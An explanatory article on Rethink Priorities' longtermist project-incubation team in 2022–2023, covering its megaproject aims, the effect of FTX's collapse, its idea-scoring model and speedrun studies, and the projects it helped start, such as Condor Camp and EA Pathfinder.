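# Rethink Priorities' work on founding new longtermist and AI safety projects, 2022–2023

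## What was the team, and what was it trying to do?

The General Longtermism team was a small group of researchers at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In 2022 and 2023 it tried to launch new organisations that would reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. It renamed itself the Existential Security team in spring 2023. Most of the public record of its work consists of posts by its own members, which are candid but not independent.

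Peter Wildeford and Marcus Davis founded Rethink Priorities in 2018 as a six-month experiment, with $12,500 of their own money. In its review of 2022, Rethink Priorities (2022) reported 58 permanent staff and about $7.5 million of spending that year on animal welfare, global health, surveys and longtermism. The organization is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that supplied most of the team's funders and readers. Some in the movement hold a view called longtermism, that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The Global Priorities Institute's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* gives a stronger version, which holds that the most cost-effective ways to do good are those that influence the future thousands or even millions of years away. Longtermists put existential risk near the top of their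 priorities, because a catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent all later generations from existing.

### Plenty of money, few large projects

In *Is effective altruism growing?*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in July 2021, Benjamin Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes and were giving away about $420 million a year, around 1% of the total. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna accounted for $22.5 billion of the commitments, and the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange under Sam Bankman-Fried, accounted for $16.5 billion. Todd called this a "funding overhang" because money had grown faster than the number of people able to use it well. He wrote that the movement was short of people who could run big projects or think of good ways to spend large sums. He also warned that his total could easily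 be off by $10 billion, and that FTX could lose 80% of its value in a market crash.

In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, published in May 2022, the philosopher William MacAskill (2022) argued that projects able to absorb a lot of money had become more valuable, even if they were somewhat less efficient. Spending only the annual return on the movement's capital would mean giving away about $2 billion a year, he wrote, and fields such as AI risk and the worst biological risks had few or no organisations that could use such sums. MacAskill himself worked for the FTX Future Fund, through which the FTX founders meant to give their money away. At its launch in February 2022, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Its staff wanted "massively scalable projects" and were thinking about recruiting founders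 for them directly.

People in the movement called such things megaprojects. The *Megaprojects* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, defines them as projects that cost $100 million or more a year. Michael Aird of Rethink Priorities explained their appeal in *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects* (2022). He argued that a movement that has long had little money will have learned to look for cheap, efficient projects, and so will have neglected expensive ones that are also worth doing. He saw no value in large budgets themselves, and wrote that achieving the same result for less money is generally better. But he also saw a reason to choose a large project occasionally even when a smaller one would achieve as much, because the people who run it learn skills they can use on the next.

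A commenter on Aird's post illustrated this with numbers. Suppose a movement has $2 billion, and a baseline charity produces one unit of good for every $2,000, however much it receives. Project Alpha costs $100,000 and yields 1,000 units, at $100 each. Project Beta costs $100 million and yields 200,000 units, at $500 each. The movement funds both, spends $200,000 on research to find one more project of either kind, funds that too, and gives the rest to the baseline charity. It ends up with 1,151,800 units if it finds a second Alpha and about 1.3 million if it finds a second Beta. (The commenter wrote 1.35 million, an arithmetic error that doesn't change the ranking.) A second Beta is the better find, even though it costs five times as much per unit, because it moves a thousand times as much money out of the baseline charity. A project that spent $1 billion on 300,000 units would do worse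 than the baseline, despite its size. The argument also depends on the movement's budget, because a movement with $50 million could not afford Beta.

### The plan for 2022

Rethink Priorities had two reasons of its own to set up the team. In its plans for 2022, Rethink Priorities (2021) proposed to "help solve the funding overhang" by finding projects that could spend a lot of money cost-effectively. It also had to decide what its longtermist researchers should do outside AI, since it was already building a separate group for AI governance. A year later, it added more bluntly that it had created the team "in large part to work with the FTX Future Fund".

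Linch Zhang, a former programmer who had worked on Covid-19 forecasting, led the team from January 2022. Ben Snodin, Renan Araujo and Max Räuker joined in February. Snodin, who now goes by Benedict Bruckamp, had a doctorate in DNA nanotechnology and had worked in finance for five years. Araujo had trained in law in Brazil. Räuker left in May to work on AI governance. Marie Buhl joined as a research assistant in August, and Jam Kraprayoon, Joe O'Brien and Emma Williamson joined as temporary research fellows in September. This brought the team to its full size of seven about two months before FTX failed.

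Linch Zhang's end-of-2022 review for Rethink Priorities quotes the aim the team gave to people interested in joining. The team would do the research and other work needed for "faster and better creation" of longtermist megaprojects, which it defined as projects with a decent chance of reducing existential risk while spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It would picture what ought to exist in 5 to 20 years and work back to steps it could take now, such as recommending a grant or incubating a small organisation that might grow. The team also aimed to clarify which "intermediate goals" longtermists should pursue on the way to a safer future.

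Zhang then conceded that the team had instead focused on "somewhat scalable" projects, along with whatever research questions looked important at the time. The members had found it much easier to think of small projects that seemed cost-effective than of large ones, some of them preferred smaller work, and outsiders had criticised the megaproject framing. Zhang said this shift began before FTX collapsed. He was writing after the collapse, when the claim was convenient, but the team's activities support it. The two projects that its members started in 2022 were a workshop for 13 Brazilian students and a career-advice service. Rethink Priorities likewise reported that the most promising ideas needed millions of dollars, not hundreds of millions. This fit poorly with the team's original aim of finding ways to spend a large influx of money.

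The team worked in three ways. The main one, project-first, was to pick ideas that looked good assuming an ideal founder existed, study whether they were feasible, cut the list to between five and ten, and only then recruit. The team ranked its ideas with a scoring model and short studies. This approach suited a group of researchers, who could compare ideas long before anyone had to be hired.

The founder-first approach started instead with a list of able people and looked for projects that might fit them. The team argued in a later strategy document that a good match between founder and project may matter as much as the choice of project, because an excellent idea pursued by the wrong person can achieve nothing or do harm. It can therefore make sense to launch a less promising idea if an unusually suitable person wants to run it.

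Zhang called the last approach "incubation", using the word more narrowly than usual to mean giving operational support to organisations that other people had already created. He believed that many promising projects were stuck on administration, and he urged Rethink Priorities to set up a separate Special Projects team to help them. When Rethink Priorities announced that programme in September 2022, it cited its own growth from 1.5 to nearly 50 full-time equivalents in four years as evidence that it was good at operations. Part of the service was fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity gives an outside project a legal home and handles administration such as accounts, contracts and hiring. The founders keep control and pay the charity a fee.

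### What the collapse of FTX changed

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund ceased to exist. Technology shares had also been falling all year. Zhang guessed that the two events together had cut the movement's funds to a quarter of their January level, though he said he had not evaluated this rigorously. His guess looks reasonable against another estimate from the same month, in which Nuño Sempere (2022) put EA money at close to $50 billion at its peak, including $24 billion for Bankman-Fried's fortune. On those figures, the collapse of FTX alone roughly halved the total, and Zhang's guess is right if the remaining fortunes also lost about half their value.

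The argument for megaprojects had depended on a large pool of money with no better use, and much of that money was gone. Zhang concluded that any further work on new projects should aim at small, highly cost-effective ones. The team had enough money from sources other than FTX to last until the end of 2023, but it had to decide what to work on next. Zhang's two leading options were to continue with new longtermist projects or to join Rethink Priorities' AI governance team and research how to prevent an AI catastrophe.

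From November to March, the team worked mainly on that question. After three months of looking at alternatives, every member's first choice was still to help start projects. Their agreement is weak evidence that the choice was right, because they were judging work they already did. They did recognise that they lacked someone with the experience to lead an incubator. In early 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) invited people with at least two years' experience of running a start-up, an incubator or a large independent project to express interest in leading a "Longtermist Incubator" as a 6-to-12-month pilot. It described the supply of such people as a likely bottleneck.

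### The strategy for 2023

Snodin now led the team. Zhang stayed at Rethink Priorities but moved to his own research on longtermist strategy. He explained in a comment that he had never really wanted to be a manager and that health problems had left him less time for managing. From mid-May, Snodin, Buhl, Kraprayoon and Araujo worked full-time on the new plan.

In a May 2023 strategy post for Rethink Priorities, Snodin set out the team's plan for April to October. The team would spend 65% of its time on entrepreneurship, which Snodin argued could have a large impact and was neglected in the EA movement. This work would also draw on Rethink Priorities' strength in operations and add variety to a longtermism department that otherwise worked on AI governance. Another 25% was for research on broad strategic questions, beginning with what kind of EA movement was desirable, though Snodin acknowledged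 that a fairly junior team might do this badly. The last 10% was left free for urgent or personally motivating work, a category that he said would have included much of what the team did in 2022.

Snodin divided the work of starting a project into three stages. Project research meant choosing ideas and turning the best into plans detailed enough for a founder to act on. Founder search meant finding people and matching them with ideas, and sometimes with each other. Founder support meant then giving them advice on strategy and fundraising, and help with research and operations. He thought the team's advantage was in project research and that Special Projects could help with founder support. He wanted outside partners for the rest.

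The team was interested in Mike McCormick because he had assembled a group of entrepreneurs and executives willing to start longtermist projects. The team needed founders and could produce the detailed ideas that this group was short of. McCormick was tentatively planning a meeting for the third quarter of 2023, and the team set itself a deadline of 30 June to prepare five project plans for it. Alongside this project-first experiment, the team planned to spend a little time on a founder-first search, and it hoped to hire one or two "founders in residence" on contracts of 3 to 12 months.

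A founder in residence would draw a salary from Rethink Priorities while exploring an area, then found a project in it. Snodin thought the security of a job would make founding a project less risky for people who could not otherwise afford to do it. They would come to know the field well and feel that the project was their own, and they could advise the team in the meantime. But a job that begins with months of study might attract good researchers who are bad entrepreneurs. It would also cost more than giving someone a plan, and a hire who could not be vetted perfectly might harm the employer's reputation and working culture. Lower pay or a shorter contract would reduce these drawbacks, but also some of the security the scheme was meant to provide.

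When Rethink Priorities (2023) asked for money on Manifund, a charitable funding site, to run a 12-month trial, the site's co-founder Austin Chen raised a more basic doubt. He had met founders in residence at venture capital firms but knew of no breakout technology company that had begun that way. He added that a batch of founders whom the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had admitted without ideas seemed to have done badly. But he noted that Charity Entrepreneurship, which incubates charities, appeared to succeed by choosing people first and then giving them ideas. Snodin replied that the for-profit record was informative but might not carry over, and that they would learn more from a trial than from further theorising, but the trial never took place.

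### The narrowing to AI

In early June 2023, about a month after the strategy was published, Snodin announced after a retreat that the four would work only on incubation, and only on AI. They dropped the strategic research and the explicit allowance of flexible time because the incubator was ambitious for so few people. Zhang's separate research continued. Snodin said the change was less abrupt than it looked, since the team had been following the plan since March.

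The team chose AI because most of its highest-rated ideas already concerned AI, and because a narrower field would let members build up expertise and contacts that founders could use. AI projects had also come to look more feasible, which Snodin attributed to greater public awareness of the danger in *Incubating AI x-risk projects* (December 2023). The team's page, Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*, soon listed US policy and the governance of AI laboratories as the team's main interests. The team had begun partly as a home for longtermist work outside AI, but it now worked only on AI, as did colleagues who had specialised in AI governance from the start.

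## How did it choose among hundreds of project ideas?

The team started in 2022 by collecting a few hundred ideas from existing lists and conversations with experts, and added some of its own. It then removed duplicates and anything too vague, too hard to scale up or clearly of little use, which left just over 100. Marie Buhl and Renan Araujo quickly scored these with some help from colleagues, and the team used the scores to decide which to study further.

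Zhang admitted that this account made the process sound tidier than it was. He led the first attempt at a scoring model, Räuker and Araujo then took it over, and Buhl and Araujo reworked it from August. By the time the model was nearly good enough to publish, FTX had collapsed and large projects had lost much of their appeal.

### Scoring the ideas

The team used a weighted factor model, a table in which each option gets a score on several weighted criteria and the weighted scores add up to a total. The criteria were impact at scale, tractability (how feasible the project is), downside risk, the team's own comparative advantage, and cost.

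The table below, including its weights, is an invented example. Scores run from 1 to 5, with 5 always best, so a cheap project scores high on cost and a safe one scores high on downside risk.

| Invented project | Impact at scale (40%) | Tractability (20%) | Downside risk (15%) | Comparative advantage (15%) | Cost (10%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic shelters | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.25 |
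| Policy course | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.60 |

The course wins under the original weights, but if impact counts for 60% and the other weights fall to 15%, 10%, 10% and 5%, the shelters win by 3.85 to 3.40, even though nobody has learned anything new about either project. Adding scores also lets a project's strengths make up for a fatal defect. Shelters that nobody can build would have no impact, but with a 1 for tractability they would still total 3.05 under the original weights.

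According to Snodin's strategy post, the team grouped ideas by their average rank and by how much the scorers' rankings differed. Considering disagreement makes sense for choosing what to research. If one scorer ranks an idea near the top and another ranks it near the bottom, a few hours of reading may settle who is right, whereas more research probably won't improve an idea that everyone finds mediocre.

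### Thirteen short studies

The team then researched individual ideas in "speedruns", each taking about 10 to 15 hours over a few days. It had planned at least 20 and finished 13 when FTX's collapse made it stop and reassess. Buhl explained in Rethink Priorities' *Scalable longtermist projects* (2023) that the researchers were in their first months on the team and had no expertise in their subjects, and that the work was partly meant to train them. They chose topics by score, but also by personal interest, urgency and how much work already existed.

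The team published only three speedruns and did not pick them for being the most promising. It held the others back because they were confidential, were useful only internally, had grown into larger projects or would have taken too long to prepare. A reader had pointed out that selective publication could hide the disappointing ideas, and the team released a list of the unpublished topics, including an organisation to audit AI systems, another for AI whistleblowers, and manuals for restarting civilisation.

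**Food in a nuclear winter.** Buhl wrote Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun* on food production after a nuclear war, when smoke could block sunlight and ruin harvests. The project would run increasingly large trials of foods that might replace the lost crops, such as seaweed, protein extracted from leaves, and produce from simple greenhouses. Successful trials might persuade governments to prepare plans. Good plans would shorten a famine, reducing fighting over food and the chance that civilisation collapses.

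Buhl's calculation follows the same steps. She put the chance of a major nuclear war this century at 5% to 26%. The lower figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. For the upper one, Buhl took the researcher Luisa Rodriguez's estimate of a 0.38% chance per year of a war between the US and Russia and compounded it over 78 years. Allowing for an 11% chance that such a war causes a nuclear winter, she put the existential risk from a full-scale war at 0.12% to 2%, and the risk from nuclear war over the whole century at about 0.18%. She guessed that good food plans would remove 5% to 30% of the risk, and that trials costing $10 million to $100 million had a 15% to 60% chance of producing such plans.

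The simplest way to combine these numbers is to take the middle of each range. A risk of 0.18% is 18 basis points (a basis point is 0.01 percentage points). Multiplying 18 by 17.5% and then by 37.5% gives a reduction of about 1.2 basis points for $55 million, or roughly $47 million per basis point. Buhl's own estimate was about $260 million per basis point. She used Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that repeatedly draws random values from every range and shows the spread of results.

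Much of the gap comes from how the ranges are averaged. When a range is wide, its midpoint is close to the high end in relative terms, so multiplying midpoints makes the typical result look too good. Geometric midpoints (the square root of the low end times the high end) reduce this effect, and using them for every range gives about $154 million. The choice of average also mattered in the *Intermediate report on abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios* by the research group CEARCH, which valued a trial of a resilient food at about 14 times a top charity recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. A commenter cut this to about 2.5 times by averaging three estimates of the chance of nuclear winter differently.

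Buhl's answer changed whenever she refreshed the page, so she refreshed it 11 times, ignored the negative results and took the median. Her 70% interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), whose research had inspired the idea, had published estimates of its own work that were about 100 times as favourable. In its most recent paper, ALLFED put the existential risk from a full-scale nuclear war at 1% to 90%, against Buhl's 0.12% to 2%, a disagreement that no trial of seaweed farming could settle.

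The team had two rough bars for such estimates, a median bar of $500 million per basis point and a stricter one of $100 million. The project cleared only the median bar. That bar was generous, because at that rate the $46 billion that donors had committed by 2021 would buy a reduction of less than one percentage point.

Buhl thought somebody should probably do the project, but she advised the team against incubating it. ALLFED was already planning trials, and a group at Penn State University had about $3 million for related work. Both knew far more about food than the team did. She was also unsure how much food shortages add to existential risk, and gave the project only about a 10% chance of belonging in the team's top ten.

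**Protective equipment.** That low ranking came partly from a comparison with Buhl's previous study. *Speedrun* (Buhl 2023) estimated that developing a cheap, comfortable protective suit for pandemics would cost $27 million per basis point, about a tenth of the figure for food. The comparison is weak because the 70% interval for the suit, $1.8 million to $260 million, lies almost wholly inside the one for food. Buhl also took a central input, the share of biological risk that better equipment would remove, largely from two biosecurity specialists who had proposed the idea. She advised against incubating this project too, again because better-qualified groups were already working on it.

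Peter Wildeford, Buhl's boss's boss, praised the study in a comment but corrected its statistics. Buhl had allowed for a 50% chance of failure by halving the benefit, which gives the right average but the wrong spread, because half the time the benefit is zero. Her ranges also allowed negative percentages, and he thought her average for pandemic risk was probably too high. Wildeford's version gave a 50% chance that the money would be wasted, and a 70% interval of about $26 million to $12.9 billion per basis point if the project worked. Buhl's central estimate was close to the optimistic end of that range. Another commenter used different distributions and got $12 million.

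In a speedrun for Rethink Priorities, Joe O'Brien studied a prize contest that would pay tens of millions of dollars or more for solutions to open problems in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The FTX Future Fund and others had discussed prizes of up to $1 billion.

O'Brien measured the benefit in hours of research. For comparison he used the seven Millennium Prizes of $1 million each, offered since 2000 for solving famous mathematical problems. An existing estimate put the time spent on one of them, P versus NP, at a million hours. O'Brien multiplied by seven to get 7 million hours over about 20 years, or 350,000 a year. His median guess was that an alignment prize would attract half a year's worth of this attention in total, or 175,000 hours, so a $1 billion prize would cost about $5,700 per hour. In a very successful case, to which he gave a 5%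 chance, it would attract a quarter of the 7 million hours and cost about $570 per hour. He suspected that a $100 million prize would attract nearly as many people, so each hour would cost little more than a tenth as much.

O'Brien estimated that researchers had spent 3.1 million hours on AI safety up to then, so the median case would add only about 5%. He came to doubt the comparison with the Millennium Prizes. Oliver Zhang, who advised him on the study, pointed out that those prizes owe much of their appeal to their standing among mathematicians, and O'Brien concluded that existing prizes in AI would have been a better guide. Mathematicians had also worked on P versus NP for decades before anyone offered a million dollars for it, so not all their hours can be attributed to the prize. The comparison also understates the case for a prize in one respect, because a prize nobody wins costs little,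 though O'Brien thought that an unclaimed prize could damage the field's reputation.

The price per hour would matter little if someone solved a problem worth a billion dollars. O'Brien thought the main obstacle was that alignment researchers had not agreed on such a problem, or on how to recognise a solution. He was "mildly excited" about the prize, provided somebody ran it especially well. The team's published list in 2023 included the idea again, but with a smaller prize of hundreds of thousands of dollars or perhaps millions.

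### The list of 20 projects

The team repeated the whole exercise in 2023 with a new list of about 300 ideas. In March, Buhl asked the public for suggestions in *What longtermist projects would you like to see implemented?* (2023). This and private requests brought in about 80% of the list, and the team thought of the rest.

Three researchers scored them at about two minutes each. One or two trusted people in each field then looked over the best ideas. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of the top 30, and a colleague checked the reasoning. The whole process took about 100 hours, an average of 20 minutes per idea. In June, Rethink Priorities published 20 of the survivors, leaving out some that the team thought too sensitive or risky to publicise. It named five as especially promising:

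- improving information security and cybersecurity at leading AI companies
- helping those companies coordinate, for instance on safety standards or the speed of development
- bringing more people into AI policy, especially in the US
- helping researchers who make AI more capable move into AI safety
- finding buyers for technologies that protect against pandemics, such as germ-killing ultraviolet lamps

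The other 15 ranged from a public database of AI incidents to a watchdog for biological laboratories. The team warned that its judgments were shallow. Based on its experience in late 2022, it estimated a 40% chance of dropping any given idea after another 5 to 10 hours of work, or about eight of the 20.

Rethink Priorities kept the scores private because readers might trust a ranking from a well-regarded research organisation too much. A team member explained in the comments that the impact score assumed unusually good execution, at about the 90th percentile, and was "basically just a guess".

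Eleven of the 20 projects were about AI alone and five were about biological risks. But about 40% of the original 300 ideas were about AI, mainly because the team knew more people who could suggest them. The researchers also assumed that AI accounted for most existential risk. The large number of AI projects among the team's favourites helped persuade it to specialise, but that number partly reflected whom the team had asked and what it already believed.

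### A group to plan for surprises

One entry on the list was a "crisis planning and response unit" for biological or AI risks. Buhl turned the AI half into a detailed proposal for a scenario analysis group, after perhaps 20 hours of research. The group would pick developments that might upset AI safety plans within about five years and work out how organisations should prepare. Buhl's examples included strong evidence that human-level AI was less than a year away, a scandal that left the US government unable to regulate AI, and a war between the US and China. The group would also run simulation exercises to see how leaders coped under pressure.

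Buhl argued that everyone concerned with AI risk would benefit from such work but that no single organisation had enough reason to pay for it. As a cheap test, she suggested that two people spend a month on one scenario, for about $16,000 in salaries, and then ask the intended readers whether they had learned anything useful.

Buhl was only moderately keen on her own proposal. Running the group well would take strategic judgment, contacts and a knowledge of AI governance, and people with all three could probably do more good in other jobs. Leaders might not take part, and there might be few new insights to find. She also listed eight existing or planned projects that overlapped with hers, and noted that an earlier plan for a team of crisis "reservists" had never started.

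Other groups took up similar work. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued for scenario planning in AI strategy on the grounds that neither experts nor forecasters can predict AI reliably. It also founded an informal AI Scenarios Network. CFG, a European think tank, took part in the network while writing its own scenarios and consulted the AI Futures Project, which had published the scenario *AI 2027*.

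### How good was the method?

By December 2023, Snodin thought that the weighted factor model had not been the best choice. When a reader asked why, he gave four reasons, which he called an intuitive "hot take". The results had not differed much from the team's first impressions. The scorers had understood too little about each project for their scores to mean much. People at the centre of the AI risk field knew so much more that their views were worth relying on, even at some risk of bias and groupthink. And someone had to understand a project deeply to know what needed doing and what sort of founder it needed. He would have preferred to study those central people's views closely, or to build up expertise in one area, such as US policy, before looking for ideas.

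The model took a hundred hours, or two and a half weeks' work for one person, which is not long for sorting 300 ideas, even if the result mostly confirms what people already thought. The work that followed took more time. Snodin reported that the team spent many hours on projects it then rejected, and that ideas needed much more work than expected before anyone could be confident in them.

He also said that at least one area turned out to be surprisingly crowded, even after what the team thought was a fairly thorough check. The criteria may help to explain this, since none of the five directly covered how many others were already working on an idea, although comparative advantage covers part of the question. A commenter on the 2023 list asked whether the team knew why each project did not exist yet, and learned that the team had not considered this explicitly. In both of Buhl's published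 speedruns, the decisive objection was that better-placed groups were already active. An extra column in the table for existing work might have revealed this sooner.

Even an accurate ranking could go out of date quickly. Coordination among AI companies was in the top five in June 2023. The next month, leading companies announced the Frontier Model Forum, a body for working together on safety. Kraprayoon conceded in a comment that the companies' own teams were probably better placed to do this work and that the idea had become less neglected and less tractable. He still saw a gap for someone to bring in open-source developers. He also accepted that raising money for AI safety, which was missing from the list, looked more valuable than it had when the team collected its ideas.

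Other gaps lasted longer. A biosecurity specialist had told Buhl that the main problem with protective equipment was weak demand, and that companies would develop better products if someone would buy them. An engineer who had worked on a prototype agreed in the comments. By 2026 an organisation called ProEquip was trying to use charitable funding to stockpile enough equipment for essential workers in the United States. In 2023 the team already knew of one public database of AI incidents, and knew that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, was preparing another, so it advised founders to check that there was still a gap.

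Food for a nuclear winter is a harder case, because a field can have capable organisations and still lack the particular project a founder might have started. Buhl had advised against a new organisation largely because ALLFED and others were already in the field, but ALLFED's further trials depended on funding it did not yet have. At least two years after her speedrun appeared, *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* still described field trials under simulated nuclear-winter conditions as a valuable next step.

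## Which projects did it start, and at what cost?

From January to November 2022, the team spent about $721,000 on 54.5 months of full-time work, according to Zhang's review for Rethink Priorities. That is an average of about five people, at roughly $159,000 per person per year. A quarter of the money went to Rethink Priorities' operations. In that time, members of the team helped found two projects, Condor Camp and EA Pathfinder. Zhang also looked for people to run projects based on two other ideas.

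Much of the time went on research. Besides the ranking and the speedruns, Kraprayoon studied the use of ultraviolet light to disinfect indoor air and helped survey Americans' attitudes to it. Räuker developed two ideas for recruiting AI safety researchers, but nobody pursued them after he left. Snodin finished a study of advanced nanotechnology that he had begun in an earlier job. Zhang did not break down the hours or the money by activity, so the cost of each 2022 project is unknown.

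### Condor Camp

Condor Camp, Araujo's main project, sought out very talented Brazilian university students and introduced them to longtermism. The pilot took 13 students to Cusco, Peru, for sessions on subjects such as AI safety, pandemics, global poverty and animal welfare. Zhang reported that participants later founded Brazil's first university group for AI safety and its first for effective altruism. He believed the groups would not have been founded without the camp, though he had no comparison with similar students who did not attend.

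Condor Camp was looking for money at the end of 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $301,197 in June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, *Condor Camp*, 2023), and a second grant of $652,465 followed (Good Ventures, *Condor Camp*, 2024). The two grants total about $954,000, more than the whole team had cost in the first 11 months of 2022. Carmen Medina took over from Araujo as director, and the programme moved towards AI. FGV, a Brazilian university that sent seven students to a later camp, described the programme's focus as AI safety.

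After three camps for Brazilians, the organisers asked for money to run one in South Africa. In Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa*, they reported that 4% of alumni had positions in AI safety, including fellowships and research assistantships. Another 23% had done some research in the field, and 32% had shifted towards a career in it. About 70% of those surveyed replied. At the latest camp, 82% of participants said they would have been unlikely to achieve similar things without it. All these figures come from the organisers, and the last relies on participants' guesses about what they would otherwise have done.

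The South African camp had 24 participants in November 2024 and cost $61,004, or about $2,500 per participant. Participants founded AI safety groups at two universities. Over the week, the number who saw their lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering the field fell from 15 to 8, while the number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10.

Condor Camp had closed by June 2026. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey of the region by a Brazilian researcher, mentions the closure along with that of a fellowship in Mexico City. The author thought there had been enough interest in the region to start such programmes but that the field was too thin to sustain them, and warned that the field depended on one or two foreign funders. The article gives no specific reason for Condor Camp's closure. It puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety training and community-building in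 the region at roughly $800,000, which is less than Condor Camp alone received.

### Career advice and administrative help

Snodin founded EA Pathfinder with Claire Boine to help professionals with at least five years' experience move into work the movement considered valuable. It offered up to five advice sessions per person, coaching for problems such as imposter syndrome, research mentoring, and introductions to employers. Snodin spent most of his time on the project from April to September 2022, when he stepped back for personal reasons. By the end of the year, it had served or was serving 110 people, and its organizers hoped to reach 166 more in 2023. Zhang's review did not include the number who had changed jobs.

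EA Pathfinder later changed its name to Successif. In 2023, the team still counted it as a success on its page for Rethink Priorities. But *Seeking Expressions of Interest for Special Projects Next Year* (Kieran Greig and Matthew Fargo, 2023) lists the seven projects that Rethink Priorities fiscally sponsored that year, and Successif is not among them. It is unclear from Rethink Priorities' accounts whether Successif was still operating in 2026.

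When Rethink Priorities launched its Special Projects team in 2022, it distinguished between projects it incubated itself, which would eventually stop or become independent, and outside projects it fiscally sponsored. Condor Camp and EA Pathfinder began as incubated projects. The sponsored projects included Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, and later Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Epoch and Apollo Research have since left Rethink Priorities.

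In 2024 the programme worked with seven projects that expected to spend a total of $6.45 million, according to Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* (2024). By the end of 2025 it had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects, with total direct costs of $19.7 million. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* adds that the programme had five staff and had taken on 114 people for the projects it sponsored. Fees for new projects typically start at 14%.

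The General Longtermism team was responsible for little of this. Zhang wrote that his main contribution had been "just saying that such a team should be created", and that Rethink Priorities' executives and the Special Projects staff had done the rest. The team's page still listed Epoch and the Existential Risk Alliance, which ran a summer research fellowship in Cambridge, among the projects it had helped to launch or support. Both had their own founders, and Rethink Priorities gave them mostly administrative help. That help was valuable; Epoch's director said it had saved hundreds of hours of work.

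### Two searches for founders

One of Zhang's two searches was more successful than the other. In March 2022 he proposed an early-warning centre whose forecasters would watch for pivotal events and alert people in time to respond. A reader named Alex D, who had experience in epidemiology, forecasting and cyber threat analysis, replied enthusiastically. The two met weekly for months to plan an organisation with the working name Farpoint, which Alex D would lead and Zhang would advise.

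Zhang called this "tentatively a positive example" of founder search, but Farpoint still had no funding when he wrote. The team did not name it among its successes on its page in 2023, so it is unclear whether Farpoint ever started. The way Zhang found its founder would also be hard to repeat, since it depended on the right person reading a forum post.

The other search was for a team to build shelters where some people could survive a catastrophe such as an extreme pandemic. Zhang wrote planning documents and recommended grants to two possible participants. One was Tereza Flidrova, an architect in training who helped organise a weekend meeting on the subject, and the other was an engineer who wanted to test whether the work suited them. Zhang found nobody he considered an excellent choice to lead the whole project. He could not tell whether the movement lacked suitable people, he had searched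 too little, or he was overestimating how hard the job was.

By then he no longer thought anyone should start building. Money was scarcer and he expected powerful AI fairly soon, so construction fell below the cost-effectiveness that funders would require. He still favoured preparatory research and some cheaper projects to help civilisation recover from disasters, but he judged that he had done a "mediocre-to-poor job" of getting such projects going and did not expect to do much more.

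### One founding team in 2023

Snodin estimates that the 2023 AI incubator used about 2.5 FTE-years between April and the start of December, which is consistent with his staffing figures. Three people for eight months and a fourth for seven make about 2.6 FTE-years, and one person from Special Projects for four months adds 0.3. Subtracting the 0.4 FTE-years that the team spent on a separate advocacy project leaves 2.5.

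Out of about 300 ideas, the team seriously considered 19, began looking for founders for four, and found a founding team for one. It ran a full, formal search for only one project, so the drop from four to one makes finding founders look harder than it was.

The AI advocacy project grew out of the incubation research, and the team had run it internally since June. Snodin wrote that it had helped AI advocacy efforts, but he did not name the project or say what it had changed, so outsiders cannot check the claim or find out what happened to the project afterward.

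The project that did find founders was meant to prepare university students for careers in US policy. Rethink Priorities (2023) advertised for one or two people to lead it, with applications due by 25 September. It argued that people who wanted to work on AI safety research already had a fairly clear career path, while people who might work for Congress, a government agency or a Washington think tank did not. The founders would start with a cheap pilot, such as a campus policy competition, and would receive $4,500 to $6,500 a month for full-time work. Rethink Priorities promised seed money, research and administrative help, but would leave later fundraising to the founders. Applicants had to be motivated to reduce extreme risks from AI. Knowledge of US policy was desirable but not essential.

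The team chose Coby Joseph and Aishwarya Saxena, who had not worked together before. Joseph had founded a student charity that raised $300,000 over three years, and Saxena was a lawyer with a doctorate who had worked at a legal software start-up. Both had entrepreneurial experience, but Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US* mentions no job in US policy for either of them. Snodin said the search had found few candidates who knew such careers well.

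They were to begin a pilot of four to six months in January 2024. Snodin estimated the starting funding at about $65,000. Rethink Priorities guaranteed up to $50,000 to cover the founders for as long as four months, and hoped that another donor would repay it. Araujo approved a $25,000 grant through Manifund for venues and other expenses, even though the idea had come from his own team and he would help oversee the project. He disclosed both facts and argued that other funders could not decide before January. The grant therefore shows that the team believed in its project, but it is little evidence of whether an independent funder would have paid for it.

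More than a year after approving the grant, Manifund still listed it as active and had published no results. Rethink Priorities did not mention Joseph and Saxena's project in its partial list of projects it supported in 2024. The list did include a Vista Institute for AI Policy, but without connecting it to either founder. It is unclear whether the pilot took place, and under what name.

The team had set itself four measurable targets in its strategy for Rethink Priorities:

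| Target | Due in 2023 | Position in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Five detailed project plans | End of June | No count published; four ideas had reached founder search |
| One new project launched | End of October | Founders due to start in January |
| One piece of strategic research | End of October | Dropped in June |
| Eleven public outputs | End of December | Snodin named two and planned a third |

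By the time the team tried to raise money for a temporary researcher, it had moved the launch to the end of November, as Manifund's *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team research fellow hire* (2023) shows. Snodin thought the original targets were ambitious and that missing them was only a small to moderate reason to doubt the team's ability. That seems fair for the launch, which was two or three months late. The shortfall in publications was much larger, though the team had chosen to put other work first.

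### The price of a launch

Snodin estimated that five full-time people with similar skills would launch about two projects a year. This estimate doubles the year's single result, which was one launch from 2.5 FTE-years of work.

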